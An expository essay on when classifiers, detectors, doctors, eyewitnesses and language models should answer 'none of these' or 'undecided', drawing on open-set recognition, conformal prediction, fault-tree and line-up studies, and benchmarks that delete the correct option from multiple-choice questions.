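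A variant called outlier exposure trains the classifier to give every known class the same probability when an example belongs to none of them. In Li and colleagues' tests, this improved the detection of most new classes but not of handwritten digits, which look very different from the outside examples used in training. It also reduced accuracy on unusual images of known classes by more than 10%. Equal probabilities can also mean that the classifier can't decide between known classes, so users can't tell "none of these" from "undecided".

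Open-set recognition aims to sort the known classes correctly and reject classes that were absent from training. Cheng and colleagues do this by training a separate yes-or-no classifier for each class, much as the flatmates could ask about each machine separately. They then combine the answers:

P(class *i*) = exp(*g*ᵢ) / [1 + exp(*g*₁) + … + exp(*g*_K)]

The extra 1 in the denominator leaves some probability for "none of these". With scores of 2 and 0, "none" gets about 11%, but with −8 and −10 it gets 99.96%. The formula therefore takes into account the overall level of the scores, which softmax ignores.

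The method still relies on unfamiliar cases getting low scores. If the training data contain only cats and dogs, every "not a cat" example is a dog, and no example directly trains the classifier to give aeroplanes a low score. Cheng and colleagues therefore represent each class by a typical point and make the score fall with distance from it. This again assumes that unfamiliar cases are far from those points in the features the network has learned.

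### What an empty set of labels means

Conformal prediction returns a set of acceptable labels instead of a single one. For the beans, one version works like this:

1. Choose a score for how strange an object would be if it had a given label, such as its distance from the average for that kind.
2. Set aside 99 beans of each kind and calculate their scores.
3. For each label, count the set-aside beans of that kind that are at least as strange as the new object. Add one and divide by 100 to get a p-value.
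4. Keep every label whose p-value is above a chosen level, such as 5%.

The method guarantees that the set contains the true label at least 95% of the time if the new object is exchangeable with the set-aside beans, meaning that the data would be equally probable in any order. The guarantee does not cover pebbles.

*Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) interprets a set of two labels as ambiguity rejection and an empty set as novelty rejection, another name for distance rejection. Whether this interpretation is right depends on the score. The table compares a distance score with a common alternative, which treats an object as strange if the classifier gives the label a low posterior probability.

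| Object | Labels kept, using distance | Labels kept, using the posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bean | B | B |
| Borderline bean | A and B | none |
| Pebble | none | B |
| Marble (12 mm) | none | none |

The borderline bean is only 2 mm from each average, and about 13 in 99 beans are further away, so both labels pass the distance test. But its posterior for each kind is one half, and only about 2 in 99 beans have one that low, so both labels fail the posterior test. The pebble has an almost perfect posterior for B, so it passes that test.

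Hechtlinger, Póczos and Wasserman (2018) point out in *Cautious Deep Learning* that when scores are based on the posterior (the probability of each class given the case), an empty set is most likely when every class is equally probable, though the set should then contain them all. They recommend basing the score on how probable the case is given each class.

An empty set shows only that every known label failed a test that true labels sometimes fail, so even with a good score it doesn't prove that a case is an outsider. For a known case, an empty set is always an error, so it counts towards the error rate the user allowed. *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers* (2018) points out that if the allowed error rate is 20% and 20% of the sets are empty, most of the remaining predictions should be correct.

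The chance that an object with an empty set is an outsider also depends on how common outsiders are. Suppose 1% of the objects are pebbles and the rest are beans, and the machine returns an empty set for 90% of the pebbles and 5% of the beans. Out of 10,000 objects, 90 pebbles and 495 beans get empty sets, so only about 15% of the objects with empty sets are pebbles.

Unfamiliar cases don't always produce more empty sets. *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty* (2026) found this with molecules classified by whether they can pass from the blood into the brain. With an allowed error rate of 10%, 2.6% of the sets were empty for a random sample of test molecules. For molecules with new core structures, the figure was 2.3% or 5.3%, depending on which molecules the researchers had set aside for comparison. One of the two labels was right for every molecule, so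 every empty set was a false rejection. The researchers' usual software adds the most probable label to any empty set, so the method can never return "none of these".

The guarantee can fail if new classes appear. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, give an example where the next case has a 50% chance of belonging to a new class. A set of only known labels can then contain the true label at most half the time, even if the method is meant to do so 90% of the time. They add a "joker" label that stands for any class that has not appeared yet.

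To decide when to include the joker, Xie and colleagues use tests related to the Good–Turing estimate. This estimates the chance that the next animal caught will be a new species as the share of animals caught so far whose species has appeared exactly once. It gives the catch-all a prior based on data, but assumes that new classes will keep appearing as they did before. A machine that has handled thousands of beans of two kinds would estimate the chance of anything new at zero, even if the next object were a pebble.

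### How well current detectors work

A detector makes a false abstention when it declines to answer even though a correct answer is listed, and a false answer when it chooses a listed answer even though none is correct. Researchers usually set the threshold so that the detector falsely abstains on 5% of images from known categories, then count how many images from other categories it accepts.

The table compares a benchmark study, *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026), with three papers from the same year that each propose a new detector: *TINS*, *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* and *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts*. ImageNet-1K contains photographs in 1,000 classes, while CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small pictures in 10 and 100 classes. The last two columns give the false answer rate when the false abstention rate is 5%.

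| Source | Known classes | Outsiders unlike the known classes | Outsiders close to the known classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rozumnyi and colleagues | ImageNet-1K | 1.2% (plants) | 65.0% (Fi-ImageNet-1k) |
| *TINS* | ImageNet-1K | 0.2% (iNaturalist) | 61.7% (SSB-hard) |
| *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* | ImageNet-1K | 15.2% (iNaturalist) | 70.0% (SSB-hard) |
| *TINS* | CIFAR-100 | 2.9% (average) | 33.4% (average) |
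| *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* | CIFAR-10 | 0.0% (handwritten digits) | 37.3% (CIFAR-100) |

These detectors reject most images that are unlike the known classes, but they accept between 33% and 70% of images from outside those classes that closely resemble them. Rozumnyi and colleagues report these figures for one strong classifier, using whichever of 21 detectors did best on each set of outside images. This selection favours the detectors, because in practice nobody knows beforehand which outside images will turn up.

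Part of the gap for ImageNet comes from how researchers chose the images. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) explains that the standard benchmark divides its ImageNet outsiders into "near" and "far" by how hard they are to detect, not strictly by how similar they are in meaning. Fi-ImageNet-1k is also deliberately hard. It consists of 655 images that people originally put in one of the 1,000 classes by mistake, such as a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, labelled as an electric ray. The gap is also large on the CIFAR benchmarks, which do take similarity into account.

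The astronomers found a similar gap. Their detectors caught all 17 afterglows of gamma-ray bursts, whose spectra were far from those of the known classes. But with a false-alarm rate of 1%, separate detectors using different kinds of score caught only one of ten calcium-rich explosions, which looked very much like ordinary supernovae. A system that combined 16 scores caught four.

In another experiment, Rozumnyi and colleagues showed that current detectors lack the right alternatives to compare a picture with. They used models that can compare pictures with written names, and gave them the names of the 1,000 known classes and a list of other things the picture might show. The detector rejects a picture if too much of its similarity falls on the other names. With 5,000 names from a general dictionary, the best model accepted 68.9% of the Fi-ImageNet-1k outsiders. This fell to 51.3% when a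 language model suggested about 20 close relatives of each known class, and to 6.0% when the list included the outsiders' correct names.

A real detector could not have that last list, and a complete list would also contain many wrong names that the model might match to images from known categories. But the result suggests that the model already has most of the visual information it needs. The harder part is thinking of the right alternative, as it was for biologists before the chromosome theory.

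A classifier's uncertainty is a poor measure of whether an image falls outside its known classes. Some ImageNet photographs show objects from several known classes, so a classifier can reasonably be unsure which label to choose. When Li and colleagues compared these photographs with outsiders, images from none of the known classes, detectors based on uncertainty ranked the outsider as stranger only about 60% of the time. In another test, as they gave a classifier more examples of its known classes, the uncertainty about its parameters fell, and measuring uncertainty became less useful for detecting outsiders. Yang and Zhu's coin example similarly became misleading as the number of tosses grew.

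### When physicists want to find a misfit

Designers also have to decide which unusual cases a detector should report. Sasli and colleagues included 478 spectra of peculiar exploding stars in the ordinary "type Ia supernova" class so that the detector would flag only objects outside every class. Cruz-Martinez, Cuesta-Lazaro and colleagues (2026) write in *Unknown Unknowns*, a review of misspecification in machine learning for physics, that physicists make similar choices throughout their work.

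In physics, a misfit between model and data may be a discovery, although engineers usually treat one as a fault to correct. In 1998, two teams trying to measure how quickly the expansion of the universe was slowing down found that it was speeding up. They would have missed this if they had adjusted their model until the disagreement disappeared. Other misfits are only contamination, as in 2011, when faulty timing equipment made neutrinos in one experiment appear to travel faster than light. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues recommend an analysis that absorbs uninteresting misfits but remains sensitive to the others.

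A flexible model can easily fit discrepancies that are evidence of something new. Physicists often train classifiers on simulated particle collisions. When the simulation disagrees with real data, physicists can give some simulated collisions more weight until the two match. Suppose a simulation predicts 1,000 collisions in each of ten energy ranges, and an undiscovered particle adds 200 to one of them. If the correction can adjust each range separately, it multiplies the simulated count in that range by 1.2, and the excess disappears.

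A correction that had to be the same for all ten ranges would multiply each expected count by only 1.02. The range with the new particle would still have 180 more collisions than expected, or 5.6 standard deviations, which is above the five that particle physicists usually require before they claim a discovery. But this correction would also fail to remove a fault that affected only one range, and such a fault could look like a new particle.

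The review suggests deriving such corrections from control data. It also describes a more direct check, generating artificial data with a known deviation and seeing how much of it the analysis absorbs. If an artificial excess of 200 collisions disappears, the analysis could not have found a real one. This check covers only deviations that someone has thought to simulate.

Cruz-Martinez and colleagues also warn against confusing rarity with misfit. Gravitational waves from merging black holes are rare, but scientists detect them about as often as theory predicts, so the detections support the theory. The number of unusual cases can therefore be more informative than any one of them. If the bean machine should return empty sets for at most 5% of beans, a single empty set is weak evidence of a pebble. But 120 empty sets among 1,000 objects would be very hard to explain by chance, and would mean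 that something new is on the belt or that the beans have changed.

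## Whether to offer "unknown" as an explicit answer

The bean machine's designers allowed it to return an empty set, but the detective's form listed only the butler and the gardener, with no option for "neither". Whether to add such an option depends on how much a right verdict helps, how much a wrong one harms, and how people behave once they have the option.

### A rule for three verdicts

Suppose a doctor with a list of possible diagnoses can name the leading one, answer "none of these" or answer "undecided". Either of the first two answers earns 1 point if correct and loses *c* points if wrong, while "undecided" earns 0. Let *q* be the probability that the true diagnosis is on the list, and *p* the probability that the leading diagnosis is correct if the true one is on the list. The leading diagnosis is correct with probability *qp*, and "none of these" is correct with probability 1 −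 *q*.

Naming the leading diagnosis earns, on average,

*qp* − *c*(1 − *qp*) = (1 + *c*)*qp* − *c*

This is more than the 0 points for "undecided" when *qp* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). The same calculation for "none of these" replaces *qp* with 1 − *q*. So the doctor should:

- name the leading diagnosis if *qp* > *c*/(1 + *c*)
- answer "none of these" if 1 − *q* > *c*/(1 + *c*)
- answer "undecided" otherwise.

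If *c* is at least 1, the threshold is at least one half, so no more than one verdict can pass it. If *c* is smaller, both may pass, and the doctor should choose the more probable one. If wrong answers cost nothing, as in an exam without negative marking, nobody should ever answer "undecided". (This is Chow's rule for classifiers with "none of these" added as another class.)

With *c* = 3, the threshold is 0.75. The table applies it to three patients.

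| *q* | *p* | Chance that the leading diagnosis is correct | Chance that "none of these" is correct | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.05 | Undecided |
| 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.90 | None of these |
| 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.40 | Undecided |

A doctor who looked only at *p* would name the leading diagnosis for both patients with a *p* of 0.99. Naming it would lose an average of 2.6 points when *q* is 0.10 and 0.6 points when *q* is 0.60.

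The two "undecided" patients need different tests. When *q* is 0.95 and *p* is 0.55, a test that perfectly separates the listed diseases, but can't show whether the patient has one of them, would raise the doctor's expected score from 0 to 0.80. Finding out only whether the disease is on the list would raise it to 0.05. When *q* is 0.60 and *p* is 0.99, the first test would not raise the score at all, while finding out whether the disease is on the list would raise it to 0.98.

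"None of these" may also deserve less than a full point, because it doesn't identify what is wrong with the patient. If a correct "none of these" earns a quarter of a point, it needs a probability above 0.92 to beat "undecided", and the doctor should answer "undecided" for all three patients.

An extra answer can't harm a doctor who follows this rule with accurate probabilities, because the doctor will use it only when it is the best choice. So any argument against offering "unknown" must rest on how people depart from the rule. People find *q* hard to estimate, and they are bad at noticing what a list omits.

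### How people fill in "all other problems"

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the possible faults in a system into categories. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, used one for a car that won't start. The full version had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh called "all other problems". Some people saw a pruned version with only three named branches and "all other problems". Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch, and the instructions warned that the named categories probably didn't cover every possibility.

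If people had noticed what was missing, they should have assigned the whole share of the omitted branches to "all other problems". Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein give the results in a later chapter, *Facts vs. Fears* (1980).

| Who saw the pruned tree | Branches omitted | "All other problems" in the full tree | What it should have been in the pruned tree | What people gave it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
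| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The first group of students assigned only 16% of the missing share to "all other problems", and the other group only 28%. They assigned the rest to the branches that were still visible. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also thought starting failures of any kind were less likely.

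The mechanics had about 15 years' experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. That is a little harsh, since 41% of the missing share reached "all other problems", but the mechanics still gave that category less than half of what it should have had. The groups were small. The experiment shows that people's answers depend on the list, but because nobody checked the estimates against real breakdowns, it doesn't show which list gives more accurate answers.

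Doctors make the same mistake with "none of the above". Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen to 59 hospital doctors. Half divided 100% among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had the same options plus appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" 50%. Those with the long list gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" a total of 69%, although together these cover the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the short list. Doctors gave gastroenteritis 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one, so leaving out the three diagnoses nearly doubled the probability they assigned to it.

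Asking about each explanation separately can make this worse. Redelmeier and colleagues told 52 expert physicians about a man who had had a heart attack and asked each of them for the probability of just one outcome: death in hospital, death within a year of leaving, survival for one to ten years, or survival for longer. The averages were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164%. If people judge the explanations on a list this way, they may leave no probability for an unlisted one.

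The problem disappeared when there were only two possibilities. Among 149 medical students, those who judged the man's chance of surviving his hospital stay put it at 78% on average, and those who judged his chance of dying put it at 21%. So people can be consistent about a claim and its negation but badly inconsistent about a longer list of possibilities.

### Why the list has so much influence

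The simplest explanation is that people forget what they can't see. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this against two others. People might be unsure which category a cause belongs to, or they might assume that a credible diagram would include everything important. The experiment supported forgetting as a general problem and found that ambiguous categories add to it. Assumptions about credibility explained none of the effect.

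*Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005) presents evidence that forgetting can't be the whole explanation. It proposes that people start by giving every option an equal share and then don't adjust enough for what they know. In the fault tree with seven branches, "all other problems" would start at 1/7, or 14%. Pruning three branches raises its starting share to 25%, but it would need 57% to absorb the shares of the missing branches. People would therefore give it too little probability even if they remembered every cause.

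The wording of a question can have the same effect, as an example from *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* shows. People asked for the probability that Sunday will be hotter than any other day next week tend to think of two possibilities, Sunday or not Sunday, and start near 1/2. If they are asked instead for the probability that the hottest day will be Sunday, they think of seven days and start from 1/7. Ding and Feldman repeated several of the paper's experiments with 603 Americans, and most of the results replicated. *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing* (Espinosa, 2025) reports that seven of eleven estimated effects were smaller than the originals but in the same direction, and two were indistinguishable from zero.

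Adding a "none of these" box therefore affects the probabilities doctors give. On a list of two diagnoses, the box would start with a share of 33%, far too high for a hospital where the right diagnosis is missing from 5% of lists. On a list of nine, it would start at 10%. Asking separately whether the right diagnosis is on the list doesn't solve the problem, because that question has two possible answers and so invites a starting point of 50%. The best remedy is probably to tell doctors how often the right diagnosis has been missing in the past. The bias shrinks as people learn more about a subject, according to *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, although leading experts in decision analysis are still prone to it.

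Redelmeier and colleagues recommend breaking up broad categories, so that doctors compare possibilities that are about equally specific. Breaking them up can change what people do as well as what they believe. The researchers described a woman with lupus, a fever and a headache to 148 medical students, and said that many diagnoses were possible. When they mentioned only sinusitis, 20% of the students would have ordered a brain scan. When they also mentioned four more serious conditions, 32% would have. A "something else" box is therefore more useful with a few examples beside it, though the examples will influence what people think of.

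### Line-ups without the culprit

Police line-ups are a good test of "none of these" because researchers can control whether the culprit is present. A line-up contains a suspect and several "fillers", people the police know are innocent. If the police have the wrong suspect, the culprit is absent, and a witness who picks anyone gives a false answer. A witness who answers "none of these" when the culprit is present makes a false abstention.

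Roy Malpass and Patricia Devine staged an act of vandalism in front of 100 students and later showed them a line-up of five men. Half of the students received instructions that implied the culprit was there, with five numbers to choose from and no obvious way to reject the line-up. The others were told that he might or might not be there, and could circle a zero if he wasn't. James Lampinen and colleagues later showed 995 students a video of a theft and then six photographs. They varied only the instructions, some of which warned that the culprit might be absent. The table uses the counts that *A validation of the two-high threshold eyewitness identification model* reconstructed from both studies.

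| Instructions | Picked an innocent person when the culprit was absent | Picked the culprit when he or she was present |
|---|---|---|
| Malpass and Devine, no warning and no zero | 17 of 22 (77%) | 21 of 28 (75%) |
| Malpass and Devine, warning and zero | 9 of 27 (33%) | 19 of 23 (83%) |
| Lampinen and colleagues, no warning | 91% | 41% |
| Lampinen and colleagues, standard warning | 70% | 36% |

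Malpass and Devine's option seems to have prevented many false answers without reducing correct ones. But they changed the instructions and the answer sheet together, so their experiment can't show how much the zero on the sheet contributed. The groups were also too small to rule out a moderate loss of correct answers. Lampinen's much larger experiment shows that a warning helps by itself, though 70% of witnesses may still pick an innocent person after hearing it.

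Correct answers fell slightly in Lampinen's experiment, from 41% to 36%, and a drop of this kind is probably real. *A Re-examination of the Effects of Biased Lineup Instructions in Eyewitness Identification* found clear evidence that instructions implying the culprit is present increase correct identifications. It re-examined the many studies covered by an early review, which had found almost no average effect on correct identifications.

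Some of the extra correct identifications are lucky guesses. *A validation of the two-high threshold eyewitness identification model* separates a witness's ability to recognise the culprit from the tendency to guess. In both experiments, the warning reduced guessing and had no significant effect on recognition. A witness who guesses among six faces will choose the culprit one time in six, but that choice is no evidence against the person chosen, so losing such identifications matters less than the table suggests.

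In Lampinen's experiment, the warning prevented about 21 false answers for every 100 line-ups without the culprit, and lost about 5 correct answers for every 100 line-ups with the culprit. If we score these as before, the warning does more good than harm as long as the culprit is present in fewer than about 81% of line-ups. The value of *c* makes no difference here, because each changed answer goes from wrong to right or from right to wrong. This calculation treats all picks of innocent people as equally harmful, although the police will know at once that a filler is innocent. The value of offering "none of these" therefore depends heavily on how often the truth is missing from the list.

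Some witnesses need more than permission to reject everyone in a line-up. According to a review by Havard, older children correctly rejected 41% of line-ups without the culprit, compared with 70% for adults. One idea for helping children is to include a "wildcard", a silhouette with a question mark that they can pick instead of a face, which makes "none of these" as easy to choose as a person.

### Witnesses who may say "don't know"

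Nathan Weber and Tim Perfect wanted to know what happens when witnesses can also decline to decide. In The Jury Expert, a magazine about trials, they compare a witness to a quiz contestant who wins $10,000 for a right answer and loses the same amount for a wrong one. These stakes correspond to *c* = 1 in the decision rule, so a contestant who cares only about the average winnings should answer whenever they are more than 50% sure. Most people opt out of hard questions when the stakes are set this way, but witnesses rarely opt out even when their memory is poor.

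In Weber and Perfect's first experiment, 420 people watched a video of a crime and later saw a single photograph, which showed the offender half the time. Some were free to answer in their own words, but only 2% of them wrote "don't know" or anything like it. Others had a "don't know" button beside "yes" and "no", and 19% of them used it.

The "don't know" button made the remaining "yes" and "no" answers more accurate and did not change how often witnesses identified the offender. A second experiment, with 439 witnesses and line-ups of six, had the same two results. But this time fewer witnesses correctly rejected line-ups without the offender, because some who would have done so chose "don't know".

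Weber and Perfect consider this loss unimportant because the suspect goes unpicked either way. They are right about court, but the loss matters to an investigation. A witness who says "He isn't there" gives detectives a reason to look for another suspect, while one who says "I don't know" leaves them roughly where they were. Jonathan Vallano and Steve Charman point out in a reply in the same magazine that witnesses are somewhat more likely to say "don't know" when the suspect is innocent, so the answer is still slight evidence of innocence.

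Vallano and Charman also suspect that the option will reduce correct identifications, as changes that reduce false ones usually do. An earlier reform, showing the faces one at a time, had seemed to reduce only false identifications until researchers combined more studies. An experiment by Steblay and Phillips (2010), who offered some of their 378 witnesses a "not sure" option, gives some support to this caution. When the faces appeared one at a time, witnesses with the option made fewer false identifications and fewer correct ones. When the faces appeared together, the option had no significant effect on how often witnesses picked someone.

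### The case for an explicit option

A list without "none of these" assumes that one of its answers is true. If none is, even people who realise this have to give a wrong answer, leave the form blank or write in the margin. Weber and Perfect's 2% suggests that few will think of writing in the margin. Whoever reads the form then can't tell a confident choice from a reluctant one.

Asking witnesses afterwards how confident they are is not a good substitute for an option to decline because, as Weber and Perfect explain, people who have made a choice tend to look for reasons to support it. Jennifer Thompson, an American rape victim, took four or five minutes to pick Ronald Cotton from a line-up and ended up absolutely certain, but he was the wrong man. The option can prevent this only if witnesses have it before they choose.

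Offering "none of these" also gives people a reason to look for new explanations. If a hospital finds that answer on 30 forms in a month, some of its patients may have a new disease. If the forms had forced a choice, those 30 cases would be scattered among the old diagnoses. But the fault tree results suggest that offering the option isn't enough by itself. People who saw "all other problems" listed still gave it much too little probability, so somebody also has to ask what might belong there.

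### The case against it

Answering "undecided" can be an easy way to avoid work. Suppose that, for the patient with a *q* of 0.95 and a *p* of 0.55, another test would make one of the listed diagnoses 90% probable if the list is right. Naming that diagnosis would then earn 0.42 points on average. If the time and trouble of arranging the test are equivalent to losing 0.5 points, a self-interested doctor will answer "undecided" and leave the patient without a diagnosis. Without that option, the doctor would lose 0.91 points on average by guessing now, but only 0.08 by doing the test, including the time and trouble. Removing the option therefore gets the test done, but it also forces doctors to guess when they have no further test to do.

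Opinion surveys provide evidence that people sometimes choose "no opinion" even when they have one. In *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (2002), Jon Krosnick and colleagues analysed nine experiments from three household surveys. People chose "no opinion" more often when they put little effort into answering, and on questions late in the survey, when they were presumably tired. Leaving the option out did not make people's answers less consistent over time, so at least some of those who would have used it seem to have had real opinions. These results are a good reason to be careful about offering "no opinion" in surveys of attitudes, but they are weaker evidence about diagnoses and line-ups, where an answer can be consistent and still be wrong.

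The option can also protect people from a conclusion they dislike. Suppose a company investigates whether its own machine caused an accident, and both *q* and *p* are 0.95. The probability that the machine is to blame is 0.90, which is above the threshold of 0.75. But if the company argues that *c* should be 10 because a mistaken verdict would be so damaging, the threshold rises to 0.91 and the verdict becomes "undecided". It gets the same result with *c* = 3 if it claims that *q* is only 0.75. Nobody can easily refute that claim, because some unlisted cause is always possible.

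Setting *c* before anyone sees the evidence prevents people from choosing a convenient value. A convenient *q* is harder to prevent, but the company can be required to say which findings the machine fails to explain. Leaving "unknown" off the form would not remove bias, because whoever writes the list can protect a conclusion more effectively by omitting the true explanation. The fault-tree studies suggest that readers will hardly notice the omission.

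In the line-up studies, offering "unknown" as an option drew in some people who could have answered correctly, but in most of them this loss was small compared with the number of false answers prevented. Even a small loss may be too much when the true answer is nearly always on the list and a wrong answer does little harm. That may be true of a language model that answers quiz questions, but not of one that suggests diagnoses. On balance, an explicit option seems right wherever the list may well be incomplete and a false answer is harmful, provided that people have to justify using it.

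### One label or two

Many line-up procedures treat "undecided" as a kind of "none of these". *Measuring lineup fairness from eyewitness identification data* explains that witnesses are usually encouraged to reject the line-up if they are unsure whether the culprit is in it. In *Phenotypic mismatch between suspects and fillers but not phenotypic bias*, witnesses who saw all the photographs at once could answer "not present" or "do not know", but the researchers counted both as rejections.

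That is reasonable if the only question is whether witnesses pick the suspect. For other purposes it discards evidence, as an example with invented numbers shows.

| Answer | Per 100 witnesses, culprit absent | Per 100 witnesses, culprit present | How strongly it favours "absent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not there" | 50 | 10 | 5 to 1 |
| "Don't know" | 25 | 20 | 1.25 to 1 |
| Both counted together | 75 | 30 | 2.5 to 1 |

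Counting the answers together makes a firm rejection look half as strong as it is, and an uncertain witness twice as informative.

Two labels are harder to use than a single "unknown". People have to judge whether the list is complete as well as which item is best, and some will confuse the labels or choose between them almost at random. A single "unknown" is good enough when the next step is the same either way, as when a quiz host moves on to the next contestant. It is a poor choice for doctors, detectives and scientists, because they have to decide whether to test the explanations they have or look for new ones.

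Even with separate labels, a bare verdict doesn't give the next person enough to go on. It should come with three things.

| What to report | With "undecided" | With "none of these" |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence | The findings that the leading candidates explain about equally well, or the reason to think the list may be incomplete | The findings that the candidates fail to explain, how large the misfit is, and whether anyone has repeated the measurements |
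| The candidates tried | Those still in contention, with a rough probability for each | All of them, with the evidence against each one and how people drew up the list |
| What would change the verdict | A test that would turn out differently for the remaining candidates, or a check for missing ones | A new explanation that accounts for the findings, or a fault in the data or in an assumption that the candidates share |

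Having to write this down makes "unknown" less attractive as a way to avoid work, and it gives critics something to check. The company with the faulty machine, for example, would have to name a finding that the fault doesn't account for, or admit that it has none.

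## How language models respond when no listed answer is correct

Language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, also choose from lists, and their instructions sometimes rule out answering "none of these". *ProbMedTOD* (2026) describes a program that takes patients' histories. One of its prompts tells the model to pick exactly five diagnoses from a list, even if an unlisted condition seems correct.

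Researchers test whether models reject wrong options by deleting the correct answer from a multiple-choice question and leaving the model free to decline. If the model picks one of the remaining options, it has given a false answer. A good test also leaves some questions intact and counts how often the model wrongly declines to answer them, because a model that always declines would never give a false answer.

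### Deleting the right answer

Recent tests of this kind follow *Wait, that's not an option* (2025), in which Gracjan Góral and colleagues tested whether models notice that every option is wrong. Many models that developers had trained to behave as people want still picked one. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (multiple-choice question answering), Kim and Jung (2026) repeated the experiment using mathematics questions with ten options each. They deleted the right answer and let the model choose one of the other nine or write "ABSTAIN". They told the model that it would gain 4 points for a right answer, lose 1 for a wrong one and get 0 for abstaining, and that it should abstain if none of the choices was correct.

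Deleting the official answer from a multiple-choice question can leave another correct option. One question asked for the ratio of 15 toucans to 60 parrots, and its options included both 1:4 and 15:60. Kim and Jung removed 119 questions for problems like this or doubtful answer keys, leaving 1,118.

Kim and Jung tested nine models on questions whose correct answer was missing from the list. The rate of false answers ranged from 9.9% (Gemini 3.0 Flash) to 52.2% (GPT-4.1-nano). A model that can't solve a problem is unlikely to notice that the solution is missing, so they also calculated each model's rate on just the questions it had answered correctly all three times with the full list. On these, GPT-5 still gave a false answer in 10.2% of cases, Claude Sonnet 5 in 19.4% and GPT-4.1-nano in 45.5%.

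In two replies, GPT-5-mini worked out an answer that ruled out every listed option, but chose one anyway. One question asked for the sum of an infinite series. When the correct option, 1.581, was listed, the model calculated 1.58198 and chose correctly. When that option was missing, it calculated 1.58198 again but picked 1.618, writing that this was the closest choice. On another question, it correctly worked out the answer 3 and noted that 3 was not listed, but concluded that the intended answer must be 6, which is the answer to a better-known problem. The instructions said to abstain in this situation, though guessing what the examiner meant is a sensible way to deal with a misprint.

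The wording of the instruction made a large difference. The table shows how often three of the models gave a false answer on questions they had reliably solved.

| Instruction about abstaining | Gemini 3.0 Flash | GPT-5-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstaining is allowed; maximise your expected score | 31.2% | 23.5% | 41.1% |
| Abstain if you are unsure | 32.5% | 21.5% | 48.2% |
| Abstain if none of the choices is correct | 9.1% | 12.8% | 27.6% |

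Telling models to abstain when unsure helped three of the six models in this comparison and made the other three slightly or clearly worse. That makes sense if "undecided" and "none of these" are different verdicts. The instruction doesn't apply to a model that has just calculated 1.58198, because that model isn't unsure of the answer.

Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from half a point to 2 points had little effect. Gemini 3.0 Flash's rate was 10.2% with the smallest penalty and 9.9% with the largest. But both penalties were small compared with the 4 points for a right answer. Under the decision rule for doctors, a model should answer whenever its chance of being right is above 11% with the smallest penalty and above 33% with the largest, so the increase should have changed only answers whose chance of being right was between those figures. The experiment is therefore little evidence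 of how models would respond to a much larger penalty.

Kim and Jung offered "ABSTAIN" only after deleting the right answer, so their experiment can't show how many right answers the models would have replaced with "ABSTAIN" if they had seen the better instruction with the full list.

Models probably do better on this test in mathematics, because they can work out the answer first and then look for it among the options. When Kim and Jung told models to answer without any explanation, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's rate of false answers on questions it had solved rose from 13.6% to 69.5%. GPT-5-mini's rate barely changed, perhaps because it can reason before it writes its reply. It gave false answers to 46.5% of 340 questions from many subjects, compared with 14.4% in mathematics. The 340 questions also had fewer options, so the subject may not explain the whole difference.

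### Printing "none" on the list

Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, counted both kinds of mistake. They used groups of five questions about a long passage, each with four options, and deleted the right answers to two questions in every group. Eleven text models then saw the questions in different formats:

- **Pooled list.** The options for all five questions appeared in one long list. The model had to match each question with an option, or write "none" if its answer was missing.
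- **Separate questions with an instruction.** Each question had three options of its own, and the model could write "none".
- **Separate questions with a printed option.** Each question had three options and a fourth that said none of the answers was correct.

The separate questions always had the same number of options, so a model couldn't tell from a short list that something was missing. The table gives the results for two models.

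| | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| False answers, pooled list | 16.7% | 99.8% |
| False answers, separate questions with an instruction | 12.0% | 97.5% |
| False answers, separate questions with a printed "none" | 10.3% | 45.7% |
| False abstentions, pooled list | 20.3% | 0.0% |
| False abstentions, separate questions with a printed "none" | 18.0% | 18.9% |

All eleven models gave fewer false answers on separate questions with a printed "none" than on the pooled list, and all except Gemini 3.8 Flash made more false abstentions. The pooled list is also harder to search, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of printing "none". Comparing separate questions that print "none" with those that only give an instruction isolates its effect on false answers. Printing "none" reduced false answers for every model, with reductions ranging from 1.7 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash to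 55.0 for Qwen2.5-7B. Eltahir and colleagues give no false abstention rate for separate questions with only an instruction, so the effect of printing "none" on false abstentions is less clear.

The printed option seems to help most when a model doesn't follow the instruction. In a second set of reading questions, it cut Qwen2.5-7B's rate of false answers from 81.6% to 18.9% but made almost no difference to Gemini 3.8 Flash's, which was already 10%. Similarly, witnesses used a "don't know" button far more often than they wrote the words unprompted.

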